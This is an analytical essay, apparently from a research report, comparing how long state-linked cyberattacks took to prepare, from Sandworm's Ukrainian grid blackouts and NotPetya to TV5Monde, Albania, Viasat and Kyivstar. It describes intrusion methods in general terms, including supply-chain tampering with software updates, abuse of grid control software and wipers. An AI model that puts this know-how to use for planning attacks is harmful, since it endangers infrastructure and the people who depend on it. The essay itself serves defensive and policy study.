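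Dragos later reassessed the attack and concluded that the attackers meant the blackout as a first step, after which the loss of protection could have led to physical damage. Slowik also thought they had hoped for more widespread outages, SecurityWeek reported. Another version of Industroyer was set to activate on the morning of 20 December. The attackers had built it before the first blackout, so it was part of the original plan rather than a response to Ukrenergo's quick recovery. There is no record of a second blackout that day.

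A trial on a single relay would probably have exposed the reversed addresses. E-ISAC and SANS believed that the 2015 attackers had tested their tools carefully, and it is not known why the 2016 attackers missed this fault. They may have lacked the equipment or run short of time. Sandworm cut the power at the chosen place and time, which was the simpler part of its plan, but failed at the part that might have prolonged the outage.

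### Thirty-one months or twelve

Maschmeyer's 31 months for the 2016 attack include the whole operation behind the 2015 blackout. This is partly justified, because the attackers learned from the first blackout, but the second victim was a different company and Sandworm had to break into it separately. A government planning an attack would also want to know how long the second attack took a group that had already carried out the first. By Maschmeyer's figures, it took about twelve months, or less if Sandworm paused after December 2015. It could have taken longer if Sandworm began writing Industroyer before the first blackout, but no published evidence dates the start of that work.

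The choice of starting point affects Maschmeyer's wider argument. He presents the two blackouts as support for the subversive trilemma, because the attackers attempted a more intense effect in 2016 and took longer to achieve it. If the second attack is timed separately, it took less time than the first, although it was more ambitious. The programming mistake still fits his view that greater intensity reduces control, but the comparison of 31 months with 19 does not show that it reduces speed. Maschmeyer's starting point would give the October 2022 attack a lead time of about eight years and five months.

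### The failed attempt of April 2022

On 8 April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian operators discovered Industroyer2, a new version of the Industroyer malware. According to Black's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023), the GRU hoped to cause regional power cuts as Russian forces turned towards the east of the country. Ukrainian defenders detected and neutralised the malware shortly after the attackers used it. Black takes this as a sign that Ukraine had improved its monitoring of industrial networks after the blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

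Proska and colleagues note that the new version lacked the original's wiper module and many of its other disruptive components. They see this as part of an effort to make such attacks simpler to carry out, and they found signs of the same effort in documents setting out requirements for Russian offensive cyber projects. A simpler tool can be quicker to prepare, but this one caused no blackout.

According to Black, Russian hackers used footholds at the start of the invasion that they had prepared over the previous year, and some of the GRU's dated back to 2019. They used up many of these in the first week. They then had to find new ways in while their commanders' priorities kept changing with the war, and they turned to simpler methods such as exploiting known flaws in routers, email servers and other internet-facing equipment.

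### October 2022

Sandworm's first known trace in the attack of 10 October 2022 was a program on an internet-facing server, dating from June. About a month later, the group installed software that gave it a hidden connection into the network. For up to three months before the blackout, it could then reach the server that controlled the victim's substations, so it gained that access no earlier than about 10 July.

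Sandworm relied on tools already present in the victim's systems, a technique called living off the land, instead of bringing a program like Industroyer. The control server ran MicroSCADA, which has its own command language, and the attackers apparently needed only a few short files to make it issue commands to the substations. The victim's version was so old that it accepted such commands by default, a feature the manufacturer had switched off in new versions since 2014.

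*Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (The Record, 2023) reports that Ukraine's cybersecurity agency attributed the intruders' success mainly to weak separation between office and control networks. A victim with newer software and better separation would probably have taken longer to attack.

Two days after the blackout, Sandworm released a version of the wiper CaddyWiper in the victim's office network. The wiper did not affect the control server, even though the attackers had been deleting their traces there. Proska and colleagues suggest that different people or teams may have failed to coordinate. By their account, the attackers had also become less ambitious inside the control network, where they did little beyond issuing commands. In 2015 and 2016 they had added several measures to delay recovery.

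### Whether 2022 marks a new speed

Sandworm apparently needed only about two months, until 23 September, to develop its means of attacking the substations. Proska and colleagues think the group could quickly develop similar attacks on control systems from other manufacturers. According to Maschmeyer's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Dan Black, one of the investigators, called the operation the start of a "new era" in cyber conflict.

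Sandworm developed its weapon much faster in 2022 than in 2016, but the figures do not show that the whole operation became faster. In 2016 it seems to have built Industroyer before it entered the control network, over a period that may have approached a year. In 2022 it apparently worked out how to attack the substations after it had reached the server, and finished in about two months. From entering the control network to cutting the power, it took 16 days at most in 2016 and up to three months in 2022, so by that measure it had become slower. The access time looks shorter in 2022, at a little over three months against about eight, but the 2022 figure is only a minimum.

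The 2022 attack also required less work, because Sandworm attacked one organisation through one product and used functions the product already had. The 2015 attackers had to learn three management systems at three companies, and the 2016 attackers wrote software for four kinds of equipment.

Maschmeyer's main reply to the claim of a new era is that Sandworm had been learning about MicroSCADA for years. The 2016 attack had already used commands specific to it. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the group would have succeeded in 2022 without what it learned from the two earlier blackouts. Slowik's analysis, written four years before the 2022 attack, supports his main point. The wiper in Industroyer searched for MicroSCADA files, so its developers had studied the product by December 2016 at the latest.

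Maschmeyer adds that attacking a grid through its own controls was not new, since Sandworm had done so in 2015. He also raises the possibility that an insider helped the attackers in 2022, which would have saved them time. There is no evidence for this, and he revised the article after publication to stress that the idea was speculative.

Maschmeyer nevertheless accepts that two months is a significant improvement. His argument about earlier learning implies that Russia might attack another MicroSCADA user within a few months, because it does not have to repeat the years it spent studying the product. A state with no experience of the product could not count on doing so. The dispute is over how quickly an experienced group could attack a product it has never studied. Proska and colleagues expect it to be fast then too, but the October attack does not test this, because Sandworm had worked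 on MicroSCADA before.

Events in 2023 offer some evidence that Sandworm could not routinely prepare a blackout in two months. A group with that ability could have attempted several that year, while the war continued. In November 2023, The Record found no public reports of destructive Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian energy facilities that year, though it did report one failed attempt by a different GRU unit. The evidence is not strong, because Ukraine often keeps such incidents secret, and the October 2022 attack became public only thirteen months later. Russia may also have preferred to use missiles.

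### Whether the hack made any difference

Proska and colleagues write that the October 2022 attack caused an unscheduled power outage. The attackers' command file is missing, but the researchers infer that it contained commands to open the substations' breakers. They have not published how many people lost power or for how long.

The missile strikes led Ukraine to order emergency shutdowns that lasted several hours. Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant told The Record that the firm could not separate these events from the hack well enough to say how many people the hack alone affected or for how long.

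Victor Zhora, then a senior official at the Ukrainian agency responsible for cyber defence, took part in the investigation and was more doubtful. He told Maschmeyer that it was unclear whether the outage came from the cyberattack or from strikes that had unbalanced the entire power grid. Maschmeyer concludes that any effect of the hack was too small to measure compared with that of the missiles.

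Mandiant and Zhora disagree less than they first appear to. Sandworm probably sent commands that opened breakers, and this probably cut some power. Nobody can say whether any household lost electricity it would otherwise have had that day. The operation is good evidence that an experienced group can prepare an attack on substations in a few months, but poor evidence that such an attack can cause a significant blackout. Although the timing looks deliberate, the operation cannot count as a confirmed precise disruption.

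The Ukrainians had also been learning. They needed up to six hours to restore power in 2015 and 75 minutes in 2016, and in April 2022 they stopped the attack before it caused a blackout. Over the same years, Sandworm's preparations became faster and its methods simpler, but its measurable effects shrank. Maschmeyer accepts that practice makes hackers faster but maintains that speed, intensity and control still trade off at any given level of skill. That is plausible, but comparing these attacks cannot settle it, because both Sandworm and its opponents became more skilled between attacks.

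The table below gives the four times for each of the three attacks, all ending when the power went out.

| Time | December 2015 | December 2016 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 19 months from the first known email; earlier work unknown | About 12 months after the first blackout, or 31 months including it; true start unknown | Unknown overall; about two months to develop the means of attacking the substations |
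| Access time | Probably seven to nine months; possibly 19 | About eight months according to prosecutors; at least seven weeks according to the logs | At least a little over three months; upper limit unknown |
| Final-stage time | Up to six months according to Booz Allen; 14 months according to Maschmeyer | 16 days at most from the first known entry into the control network | Up to three months, possibly including 17 days of waiting |
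| Order time | Unknown; about a month if the attack was retaliation for the sabotage of Crimea's supply | Unknown | Unknown |

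## Shamoon, NotPetya and other attacks that destroyed data

The main effect of the operations below was to destroy data or disable computers, whereas Sandworm used wipers in its grid attacks to slow the victims' recovery. The attackers mostly needed less time than Sandworm had needed to cause its first blackout, because they did not have to learn how to operate a power grid.

### Shamoon at Saudi Aramco

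On 15 August 2012 a wiper called Shamoon erased data across the office network of Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company. The usual figure for the damage is 30,000 computers, as in Al Arabiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012), while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* puts it at about 35,000. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. American intelligence officials blamed Iran but offered no specific evidence, according to *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal reference work by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia.

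The date of entry is much less certain than the date of the attack. CNN reported in 2015 that a member of Aramco's IT staff had clicked on a link in a deceptive email in mid-2012. CNN had interviewed Chris Kubecka, a security adviser who worked for the company after the attack. If the report is right, the attackers had access for between a few weeks and about three months before the attack. But "mid-2012" is a rough date given three years later, and other accounts describe the entry differently.

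eWeek's *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company* quotes the attackers boasting that they got in through hacked computers in several countries. The CCDCOE says an insider with privileged access released the virus. These accounts could all be true of one operation, since the hackers could have entered the network through an email and an insider could have launched the wiper later. But if the insider did most of the work, the hackers may have spent very little time in the network.

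IBM researchers who studied later Shamoon attacks on Saudi organisations wrote that it had remained unclear how attackers gained access in the previously reported cases. The later attackers relied on emailed Office documents. This makes CNN's account of the 2012 attack plausible but does not help establish when the attackers first gained access.

Aramco cut its systems off from outside access after the attack. According to Recorded Future's *Cyber Attacks in the Spin Cycle*, the company announced on 28 August, 13 days after the attack, that they were working normally again. CNN reported that Aramco needed five months to fully restore its network.

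Oil production continued throughout. Abdullah al-Saadan, the Aramco vice-president who led the inquiry, said the attackers had wanted to stop the flow of oil and gas but had failed (Gueta, 2012, *Targeted Attack Against Aramco Was Aimed to Stop Oil Production*). If he was right about their aim, Shamoon was unsuitable because it erased office computers, while Aramco said it ran exploration and production on isolated networks.

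The attack interfered with sales. According to CNN, Aramco had to turn away tanker trucks because it could not process their orders, and after 17 days it began giving oil away within Saudi Arabia to keep supplies moving.

As an attack on an office network, Shamoon was fairly precise. It struck one chosen company, and the attackers had written a start date and time into the code. The Qatari gas company RasGas went offline less than two weeks later, but the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the outage to suspected state-sponsored attackers, which suggests a second operation rather than accidental spread from the first.

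### Why office computers take less preparation

Wiping 30,000 office computers mostly means repeating the same task on each one. Most of them run the same operating system as computers in other offices, so attackers can write a wiper and test it on their own machines. Inside the victim's network, they mainly need the rights that administrators routinely use to install software on everyone's computers.

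To stop the flow of oil, the attackers would also have had to build and test a tool for Aramco's own pumps and valves, which is the second half of the work that Assante and Lee describe.

Wipers can also work despite mistakes, since one that misses some of its targets still causes a great deal of trouble. Dmitry Tarakanov of Kaspersky found that Shamoon compared dates incorrectly. In February 2013, for example, it would have treated August 2012 as still in the future. The error made no difference in August 2012. By contrast, a command sent to the wrong address leaves a circuit breaker closed, and a single programming mistake made Sandworm's tool against protective relays useless in 2016.

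### NotPetya's trial attacks

On 27 June 2017 Sandworm released NotPetya, a worm that encrypted computers in Ukraine and many other countries and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim. The demand was a disguise, since the attackers had designed the program so that nobody, including themselves, could supply a working key.

The attackers delivered NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to file their taxes. They had tampered with the program's automatic updates so that customers installed a backdoor, a hidden means of sending commands to their computers. The table lists the steps before the release. ESET, a Slovak security firm, calls the group TeleBots. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) presents the findings of investigators whom M.E.Doc's maker let into its servers.

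| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The group wipes computers at Ukrainian financial institutions in two waves | ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017) |
| January to March 2017 | It breaks into a different software company and reaches several financial institutions from there | ESET |
| 14 April | The first tampered M.E.Doc update goes out | ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) |
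| 15 May | The second tampered update goes out | ESET |
| 18 May | The group uses M.E.Doc to spread XData, an earlier encrypting program | ESET |
| 22 June | The third tampered update goes out | ESET |
| 27 June | The group releases NotPetya | Cisco Talos |

Maschmeyer counts six months of development from December 2016, when the group released malware that could spread by itself and encrypt data. The campaign had already begun by then. ESET's *The rise of TeleBots* (2016) describes the same hackers using sabotage tools against Ukraine's financial sector in the second half of 2016. The six months are therefore the time that a team already attacking similar victims took to produce its next weapon.

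Each attack tried out something that NotPetya later used. The first wave in December overwrote files and displayed a picture from a television series about hackers. The second added a ransom demand of 222 bitcoins, so large that ESET doubted the attackers expected anyone to pay. Early in 2017 the attackers practised reaching victims through a supplier. XData then combined a ransom demand, delivery through M.E.Doc and automatic spread inside a company's network.

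XData infected only 134 victims, by Maschmeyer's count. ESET thought the attack had either failed or been a test. It suggested that the attackers had not expected a clean M.E.Doc update on 17 May, and that when they released XData the next day, most customers had already installed the update and lost the backdoor.

Maschmeyer places this surprise in the days before NotPetya and uses it as evidence that the hackers had lost control of that attack. However, ESET's suggestion concerns XData. ESET lists the last clean updates before NotPetya as released by 21 June and the tampered one as released on 22 June. The episode is therefore not evidence about NotPetya, though it does illustrate a risk of attacking through a supplier, which is that the attacker does not set the release schedule. The worm's spread abroad is stronger evidence for Maschmeyer's claim that the hackers lost control.

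### Six months, 74 days and three hours

The attackers had access to the software maker for at least 74 days, from the first tampered update on 14 April to 27 June. CISA (2017), the American government's cybersecurity agency, also traced the compromise to 14 April. The attackers must have got in earlier, because ESET concluded that they had the program's source code and had taken time to learn it. Cisco Talos could not look further back because no logs survived from April or May. Ukrainian authorities said the company had last updated its server in February 2013, so getting in may not have been difficult.

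The attackers could have caused damage sooner than they did. They released XData only 34 days after the first tampered update.

The access time could be much shorter for M.E.Doc's customers. A company that installed the update of 22 June had the backdoor for five days before NotPetya arrived through it. If the worm instead spread from a business partner, the company might have had no intruder until that day.

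The release took a little over three hours. On the morning of 27 June, an attacker logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password. About 15 minutes later, at 09:12 UTC, the server began forwarding customers' requests to a machine the attackers controlled. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations after 12:31. The attackers restored the server's settings two minutes later, and someone wiped their machine that evening.

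Sandworm was able to build NotPetya in six months partly because it borrowed parts from existing malware and tools. The attackers took the disk-locking code from Petya, a criminal ransomware program, and methods of spreading from XData. They added EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the Shadow Brokers had leaked on 14 April 2017, so the finished worm was at most two and a half months old when they released it.

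### The damage, and why NotPetya was not precise

Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine. Maschmeyer estimates that it disabled about 500,000 computers there, reached 65 countries and reduced Ukraine's 2017 GDP by about 0.5 percent. The number of computers is a rough guess by one anonymous security expert, based on what he saw while helping several large companies, and the number of countries comes from an anonymous government adviser.

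The best-known estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is more than $10 billion, a US government figure that Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. When the United States charged six GRU officers in 2020, prosecutors put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion, so a total of several billion dollars is credible.

NotPetya achieved more than any other operation in Ukraine that Maschmeyer studied, and he thinks it is the only one that measurably shifted the balance of power. But the disruption was imprecise. ESET found that the worm reached companies abroad through their private network connections to branches or partners in Ukraine, and thought the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, was among the victims.

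Cisco Talos, by contrast, thought the targets included foreign organisations that did business with Ukraine, which would mean some of the damage abroad was deliberate. But it seems unlikely that Russian military intelligence meant to hit Rosneft, and the attackers could not choose which foreign companies suffered because the worm spread through whatever connections it found.

The attackers could have been more selective, because their backdoor collected the official registration number of every organisation using the software. This let them identify whose computer they had reached and send commands to it alone. ESET suspected that they had already used M.E.Doc to plant other tools quietly at high-value targets.

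NotPetya was indiscriminate because the attackers sent a worm to everyone. With the same access, they could probably have disabled a few chosen companies in the same time and left the rest alone. This fits the subversive trilemma reasonably well, since a selective attack would have traded scale for control. According to Cisco Talos, by launching the attack they also gave up a way into the 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses that used M.E.Doc.

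### BadRabbit

On 24 October 2017 Sandworm released BadRabbit, which shared most of its code with NotPetya but did far less damage. It hit about 200 targets in Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and Germany, and its encryption was reversible. Most victims were infected when they accepted a fake software update on a hacked website. Maschmeyer puts its development time at twelve months and argues that the attackers accepted lower speed and intensity in exchange for better control.

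BadRabbit was clearly less intense than NotPetya, but it is doubtful that it took longer to develop. Maschmeyer counts BadRabbit's development from about September 2016, three months before his start date for NotPetya. He takes that date from an analysis by the security firm RiskIQ, whose title describes a "long ongoing campaign of target selection", so it may mark when work began on choosing victims rather than on the program. If Sandworm built BadRabbit by correcting NotPetya's faults, as Maschmeyer believes, it made those corrections in the four months between the two attacks.

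It is also unclear whether BadRabbit hit its intended victims. About 65 percent were in Russia, which is odd for a Russian operation against Ukraine. One explanation is that the fake updates were a decoy, and that the attackers simultaneously struck important Ukrainian networks where they already had footholds. In that case, we don't know how long they had access to those networks before the attack.

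### Ukraine's election commission and Sony Pictures

The election date set the deadline for the hackers who attacked Ukraine's election commission in May 2014. They could not have planned to disrupt a vote that nobody expected, so they had at most the time since the election was called to develop the attack. Maschmeyer's shorter figure of two months fits his dating of the announcement to March. But Ukraine's parliament voted on 22 February to hold the election in May, which would fit his longer figure of three months.

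Sony Pictures lost much of its network on 24 November 2014 to attackers who also published its emails and unreleased films. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the attackers had sent phishing emails in early September, stolen an administrator's login, and mapped the network from mid-September to mid-November. By that account, which relied partly on unnamed officials, they had access for a little over two months before the disruption. Fortune later reported that the wiper had erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 PCs and 837 of its 1,555 servers. Sony said most of its accounting systems would not work again until early February 2015.

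The FBI attributed the attack to North Korea, which in June 2014 had denounced the studio's comedy about assassinating its leader. If the order to attack came at about the same time, roughly five months passed between the order and the attack.

### TV5Monde

The sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5Monde on 8 April 2015 is unusually well dated because the station had kept its logs. *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) summarises a talk by the investigators from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, confirms the date of the attack.

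The attackers first got in on 23 January, through a server journalists used to send in material. The server faced the internet and still had its default password, but it had no connection to the internal network. On 6 February they returned with an outside contractor's account, and by 11 February they had created their own administrator account. From 16 February to 25 March they searched the station's internal documentation for passwords and checked that each one still worked.

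On the evening of 8 April, the attackers changed settings on the broadcasting equipment so that it would fail when technicians restarted it. An hour later, they took over the station's website and social media accounts. At 21:48 they began erasing the software of the network equipment that carried its programmes, and the screens went black on every channel except one that had launched that day. The station had to broadcast old programmes, according to The Independent's *TV5Monde hack*. Repairs took one to two months.

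The attackers posed as jihadists, and the French government at first spoke of terrorism. Ten years later the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed the GRU.

The attack came 75 days after the attackers first gained access, or 61 days after they returned in February. TV5Monde was closer to a precise disruption than any other attack in this group. The attackers took a chosen service off the air, prevented a quick repair and apparently harmed nobody else's network. It is unclear whether they chose the date for a reason or struck when they were ready. They had finished collecting passwords two weeks before the attack, so they may have spent some of those two weeks waiting.

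### Albania's government

Iranian hackers attacked the Albanian government's computers on 15 July 2022, about 14 months after they first got in. Iran apparently resented Albania for sheltering the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group that Iran blamed for cyberattacks on its own institutions. Microsoft (2022), which investigated for the Albanian government, gives the same main dates as *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a joint advisory by CISA and the FBI.

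One group entered through an unpatched server in May 2021 and spent much of the following year stealing email. The attackers mapped the network and collected passwords in May and June 2022. A different group then encrypted files on 15 July and began wiping disks when the defenders responded. The wiping lasted about eight hours.

The 14 months probably reflect espionage more than preparation for an attack. The email thefts would have been worth the effort even if Iran had never destroyed anything. The signs of a planned attack date from the last two months, when the hackers mapped the network and set up a website to publicise the operation.

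The wiper itself seems to have taken very little time to prepare. Its timestamp is 15 July 2022, the day of the attack, although attackers can forge timestamps. It reused a component, with the same licence key, from a wiper that Iranian hackers had used against a Middle Eastern energy company in 2019. In the 2019 attack, too, one group gained access nearly a year before another wiped the data.

The wiper reached only about a tenth of the government's systems. According to an Albanian presentation published by the Council of Europe, the national IT agency stopped it by isolating all government networks. This isolation caused much of the disruption. AP's *Cyberattack blocks Albania's public online services* (2022) reported that the websites of all public institutions were down, and VATupdate's *Government still resolving non-operation e-Albania due to cyberattack* (2022) reported that most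 online services stayed off for more than a week. The Albanian news site Exit reported that the government restored service inside the country before restoring access from abroad.

Albania broke off relations with Iran on 7 September, and Iranian hackers attacked its government again before the end of the month. CISA and the FBI thought the new attack was probably retaliation. If so, the hackers, who already knew the networks and had the tools, took at most a few weeks from order to attack.

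### How much of the time was necessary

| Attack | Entry | Effect | Access time | Recovery | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamoon | Mid-2012, uncertain | 15 August 2012 | Perhaps weeks to three months | 13 days according to Aramco; five months according to CNN | CNN, Recorded Future |
| Election commission | Soon after the election was called | 21 May 2014 | Up to about three months | Within a day | Maschmeyer |
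| Sony Pictures | September 2014 | 24 November 2014 | A little over two months | More than two months for accounting systems | The New York Times, Sony |
| TV5Monde | 23 January 2015 | 8 April 2015 | 75 days | One to two months | Suiche |
| NotPetya | By 14 April 2017, at the software maker | 27 June 2017 | At least 74 days | No key for the encrypted data | ESET |
| Albania's government | May 2021 | 15 July 2022 | About 14 months | More than a week for online services | CISA, VATupdate |

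Attackers have repeatedly broken into an office network and wrecked it within two or three months, and the minimum is probably shorter. At TV5Monde, the attackers had an administrator account 19 days after their first entry and five days after finding a way in that let them move further into the network. They could probably have started erasing office computers then. They spent much of the next eight weeks learning enough about the station to take it off the air.

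These times depend on weak defences. TV5Monde had left a default password on a server facing the internet, the maker of M.E.Doc had not updated its server for four years, and the attackers who hit Albania used a flaw that had been public since 2019. Attackers would take longer to enter a network without such gaps. A victim that kept its backups out of their reach, as Ukraine's election commission did, could be working again within a day.

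## The attacks on Viasat, Ukrtelecom and Kyivstar

Three attacks on communications companies caused large outages during Russia's war against Ukraine. They hit the satellite internet provider Viasat on 24 February 2022, the telephone and internet company Ukrtelecom on 28 March 2022, and the mobile operator Kyivstar on 12 December 2023. Ukraine blames Russia for all three. Estimates of how long the attacks took to prepare range from about a month to more than a year.

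### Viasat

Viasat, an American company, sells internet access through KA-SAT, a satellite that serves Europe and parts of the Middle East. On the morning of the invasion, a wiper called AcidRain disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. Ukraine's military used the service.

Maschmeyer thinks the attack most likely took more than a year of intensive work, but he does not say when it began. If he is right, the work began before Viasat bought the network in April 2021. It also began slightly before Russia started actively preparing its cyber operations for the invasion, which Black dates to March 2021.

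Viasat has publicly dated only the last half day before the disruption. Its head of security, Mark Colaluca, described those hours at a conference in 2023. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, hackers began trying to log in to a management centre in Turin at 5 p.m. local time on 23 February 2022. They used the VPN, the protected connection administrators used to work remotely. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* puts the first attempts at around 6 p.m., which would match if that is Kyiv time. Several attempts failed, and it took the hackers hours to find a working login.

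The attackers then reached the servers that managed the modems. The first disruption came at 03:02 UTC, 11 hours after the first attempt, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Large numbers of modems across much of Europe began dropping off the network at about 04:15.

The known access time is therefore about half a day at most, but the attackers must have studied the network for longer. Colaluca said they had "a deep understanding of how our network worked". They may have gained it during an earlier, undetected intrusion or from someone who worked there. Viasat investigated whether an insider was involved and still does not know how the attackers first got into the VPN. In its 2022 report, the company blamed a misconfigured VPN device, but that does not explain how the attackers got a working login.

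The wiper, AcidRain, may have needed less preparation than the rest of the operation. The *Report on Cyber Lessons Learned during the War in Ukraine*, from the Regional Cyber Defence Centre under Lithuania's defence ministry, notes similarities between AcidRain and VPNFilter, malware used against routers in 2018. It also says AcidRain tried every storage location a modem might have, so its developers may not have needed to know these modems in detail. The whole attack could plausibly have taken more than a year to develop, but no published evidence confirms this.

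The attack was well timed, but it spread far beyond Ukraine. It took offline 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network. Viasat said that several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine and tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. The outage also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The security researcher Guerrero-Saade told MIT Technology Review that the Russians had "messed it up" and given the European Union a pretext to react (*Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion*, 2022).

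The attackers kept some control over the damage, which stayed within one group of mainly residential customers and did not reach the aircraft and government users whom Viasat served directly. In a second attack, they flooded Viasat's servers with requests and tried to keep particular modems from reconnecting, though Viasat could not establish exactly which ones. They could evidently tell some modems apart, so they may have been able to wipe fewer of them and chosen not to.

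Maschmeyer writes that the wiper disabled the modems permanently. Viasat says a factory reset could restore them, but that replacing them was quicker for many customers. It had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to the Regional Cyber Defence Centre.

The military benefit to Russia of the Viasat attack is uncertain. A senior Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, but Ukraine's security services later said that troops had switched to other channels. The Carnegie Endowment considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack weakened communications at the front. The attack disrupted the intended service at the right time, but it was imprecise, because most of the people it disconnected were outside Ukraine.

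### Ukrtelecom

Ukrtelecom, formerly state-owned, carried less traffic than six other Ukrainian providers but was probably the only one available in some rural areas. On 28 March 2022 its customers lost their connections over about five hours. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, measured connectivity at 13 percent of the company's pre-war level. This is consistent with Maschmeyer's statement that the attack cut off over 80 percent of customers. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrtelecom endures major cyberattack* reports that the company put the figure at more than 70 percent.

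The hackers used the account of an employee in territory Russia had recently occupied. They explored the network, tried to get into other employees' accounts, and then tried to disable equipment and servers and take control of the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attack on Ukraine Telecoms Provider Caused by Compromised Employee Credentials* reports that defenders detected the attack within 15 minutes and restored full service within 15 hours. Maschmeyer puts the outage at close to 24 hours.

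It is unclear how the hackers obtained the login. Kyrylo Honcharuk, the company's chief information officer, would not say whether anyone had coerced the employee, according to CyberScoop's *Russian attempts to phish Ukrainian targets with ‘war crimes’ lures unsuccessful*. He said the employee was now safe, DatacenterDynamics reported. Maschmeyer thinks it unlikely that the employee gave up the login voluntarily.

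Maschmeyer puts the preparation at one month but does not explain when that month began. One month is close to the 32 days between the invasion and the attack. If Russia got the login by occupying the place where the employee worked, it cannot have had the login for more than those 32 days and may have had it for only a few. BTW Media points out that Ukraine has not published the date. The month is therefore best read as an upper limit on how long Russia had access through this account. Russian hackers might have studied the company before the war, which would make the development time longer.

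The Regional Cyber Defence Centre instead describes the outage as a flood of traffic and names two groups of pro-Russian volunteers, XakNet and KillNet, which claimed responsibility. If that were correct, the attack would be as irrelevant to lead times as the 2007 traffic floods against Estonia.

The Ukrainian account is more convincing because it comes from the company and the state agency that dealt with the attack, and it describes what the intruders tried to do. The Lithuanian centre worked mainly from public sources and discussed the outage together with a 40-minute one on 10 March, which may really have been a flood. KillNet also has a record of claiming other people's attacks, according to The Record's *Hackers damaged some infrastructure of Ukraine’s Kyivstar telecom company*.

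### Fast, intense and controlled

Maschmeyer calls the Ukrtelecom attack "fast, intense, and controlled", a combination that would be an exception to his subversive trilemma. He attributes it to an unusual advantage, an employee's login obtained from conquered territory. The attack was certainly fast, but whether it was intense or controlled is more doubtful, because the company caused much of the outage itself.

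On the day of the attack, Ukrtelecom's chief executive, Yuriy Kurmaz, said the company had temporarily shut down service to private and business customers to protect connections for the military and critical infrastructure, as CyberScoop's *Ukrainian telecom, government blame cyberattack for most severe disruption since Russian invasion* reports. Ukraine's communications agency also said the company had restricted "most individual customers and business clients", according to LB.ua's *State Service of Special Communication and Information Protection has neutralized the cyberattack* (2022). Nobody has published how many customers would have lost service if the company had left them connected.

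The attackers may have expected the company to disconnect most of its customers. This was still a real effect of the attack, since those customers lost internet access regardless of who switched it off. But the company decided who stayed connected and when the others came back. Service returned within a day, which suggests that defenders stopped the attackers before they could do lasting damage.

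On the signs of control that Maschmeyer used to score earlier operations, the Ukrtelecom attack does well on collateral damage, since it is not known to have spread to other companies. It does badly on two others, because it was discovered early and the company recovered quickly. If the aim was to cut off the Ukrainian military, the attack also failed, at least by the Ukrainian account. It shows that a state can disrupt a large company of its choosing within about a month of getting a login. It is weak evidence that a state can do lasting damage that quickly, or decide in advance how long an outage will last.

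### Kyivstar

Kyivstar is Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with nearly 24 million subscribers. The dates of the intrusion come from Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service (the SBU, or SSU in English), who gave them to Reuters about three weeks after the attack. The Record's *Russian hackers infiltrated Ukrainian telecom giant months before cyberattack* repeats them.

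| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| March or earlier | The hackers try to get into Kyivstar's network |
| May at the latest | They are inside |
| Probably November | They gain full access |
| 12 December, about 5 a.m. | They begin destroying systems |
| 20 December | Kyivstar finishes restoring its services |

The access time was therefore around seven months or more. If "full access" means the hackers could reach the systems they later destroyed, the final stage took between 12 days and six weeks. The hackers may have spent some of this time spying. Vitiuk said one of their aims was to gather intelligence, and the SBU thought their level of access might have let them locate phones and intercept text messages. Vitiuk attributed the attack to Sandworm and said the group had prepared it carefully over many months.

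Vitiuk also thought the attack might have been easier because Kyivstar's infrastructure was similar to that of the Russian operator Beeline. Russian hackers could have learned about such a network at home, without breaking into anything. A state would not have this advantage when attacking a network with no domestic equivalent.

Vitiuk said the hackers wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and personal computers. Solntsepek, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, claimed to have destroyed 10,000 computers and more than 4,000 servers, which outsiders could not check. Kyivstar said only that the attack had affected some of its systems, The Kyiv Independent reported, but its chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, later said the hackers had nearly wiped out the company's virtual infrastructure.

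As at Ukrtelecom, the defenders caused part of the outage. Kyivstar and the security services turned off the whole network when they detected the attack because, Komarov said, "every minute meant more destruction". This time the hackers had already done serious damage, and restoring all services took eight days. The outage also affected air raid sirens, cash machines and payment terminals. According to the SBU, the attackers had planned several strikes in a row to prolong the outage, and the agency helped to stop the later attempts.

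The Kyivstar attack was closer to a precise disruption than the attacks on Viasat and Ukrtelecom. It disabled the company for days and did not spread to other companies' networks, although it harmed people and businesses that depended on Kyivstar. Solntsepek said it attacked Kyivstar because the company served Ukraine's armed forces, but Vitiuk said the attack did not seriously affect military communications. If Russia mainly wanted to disrupt those communications, Kyivstar was a poor target.

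### Was there an insider at Kyivstar?

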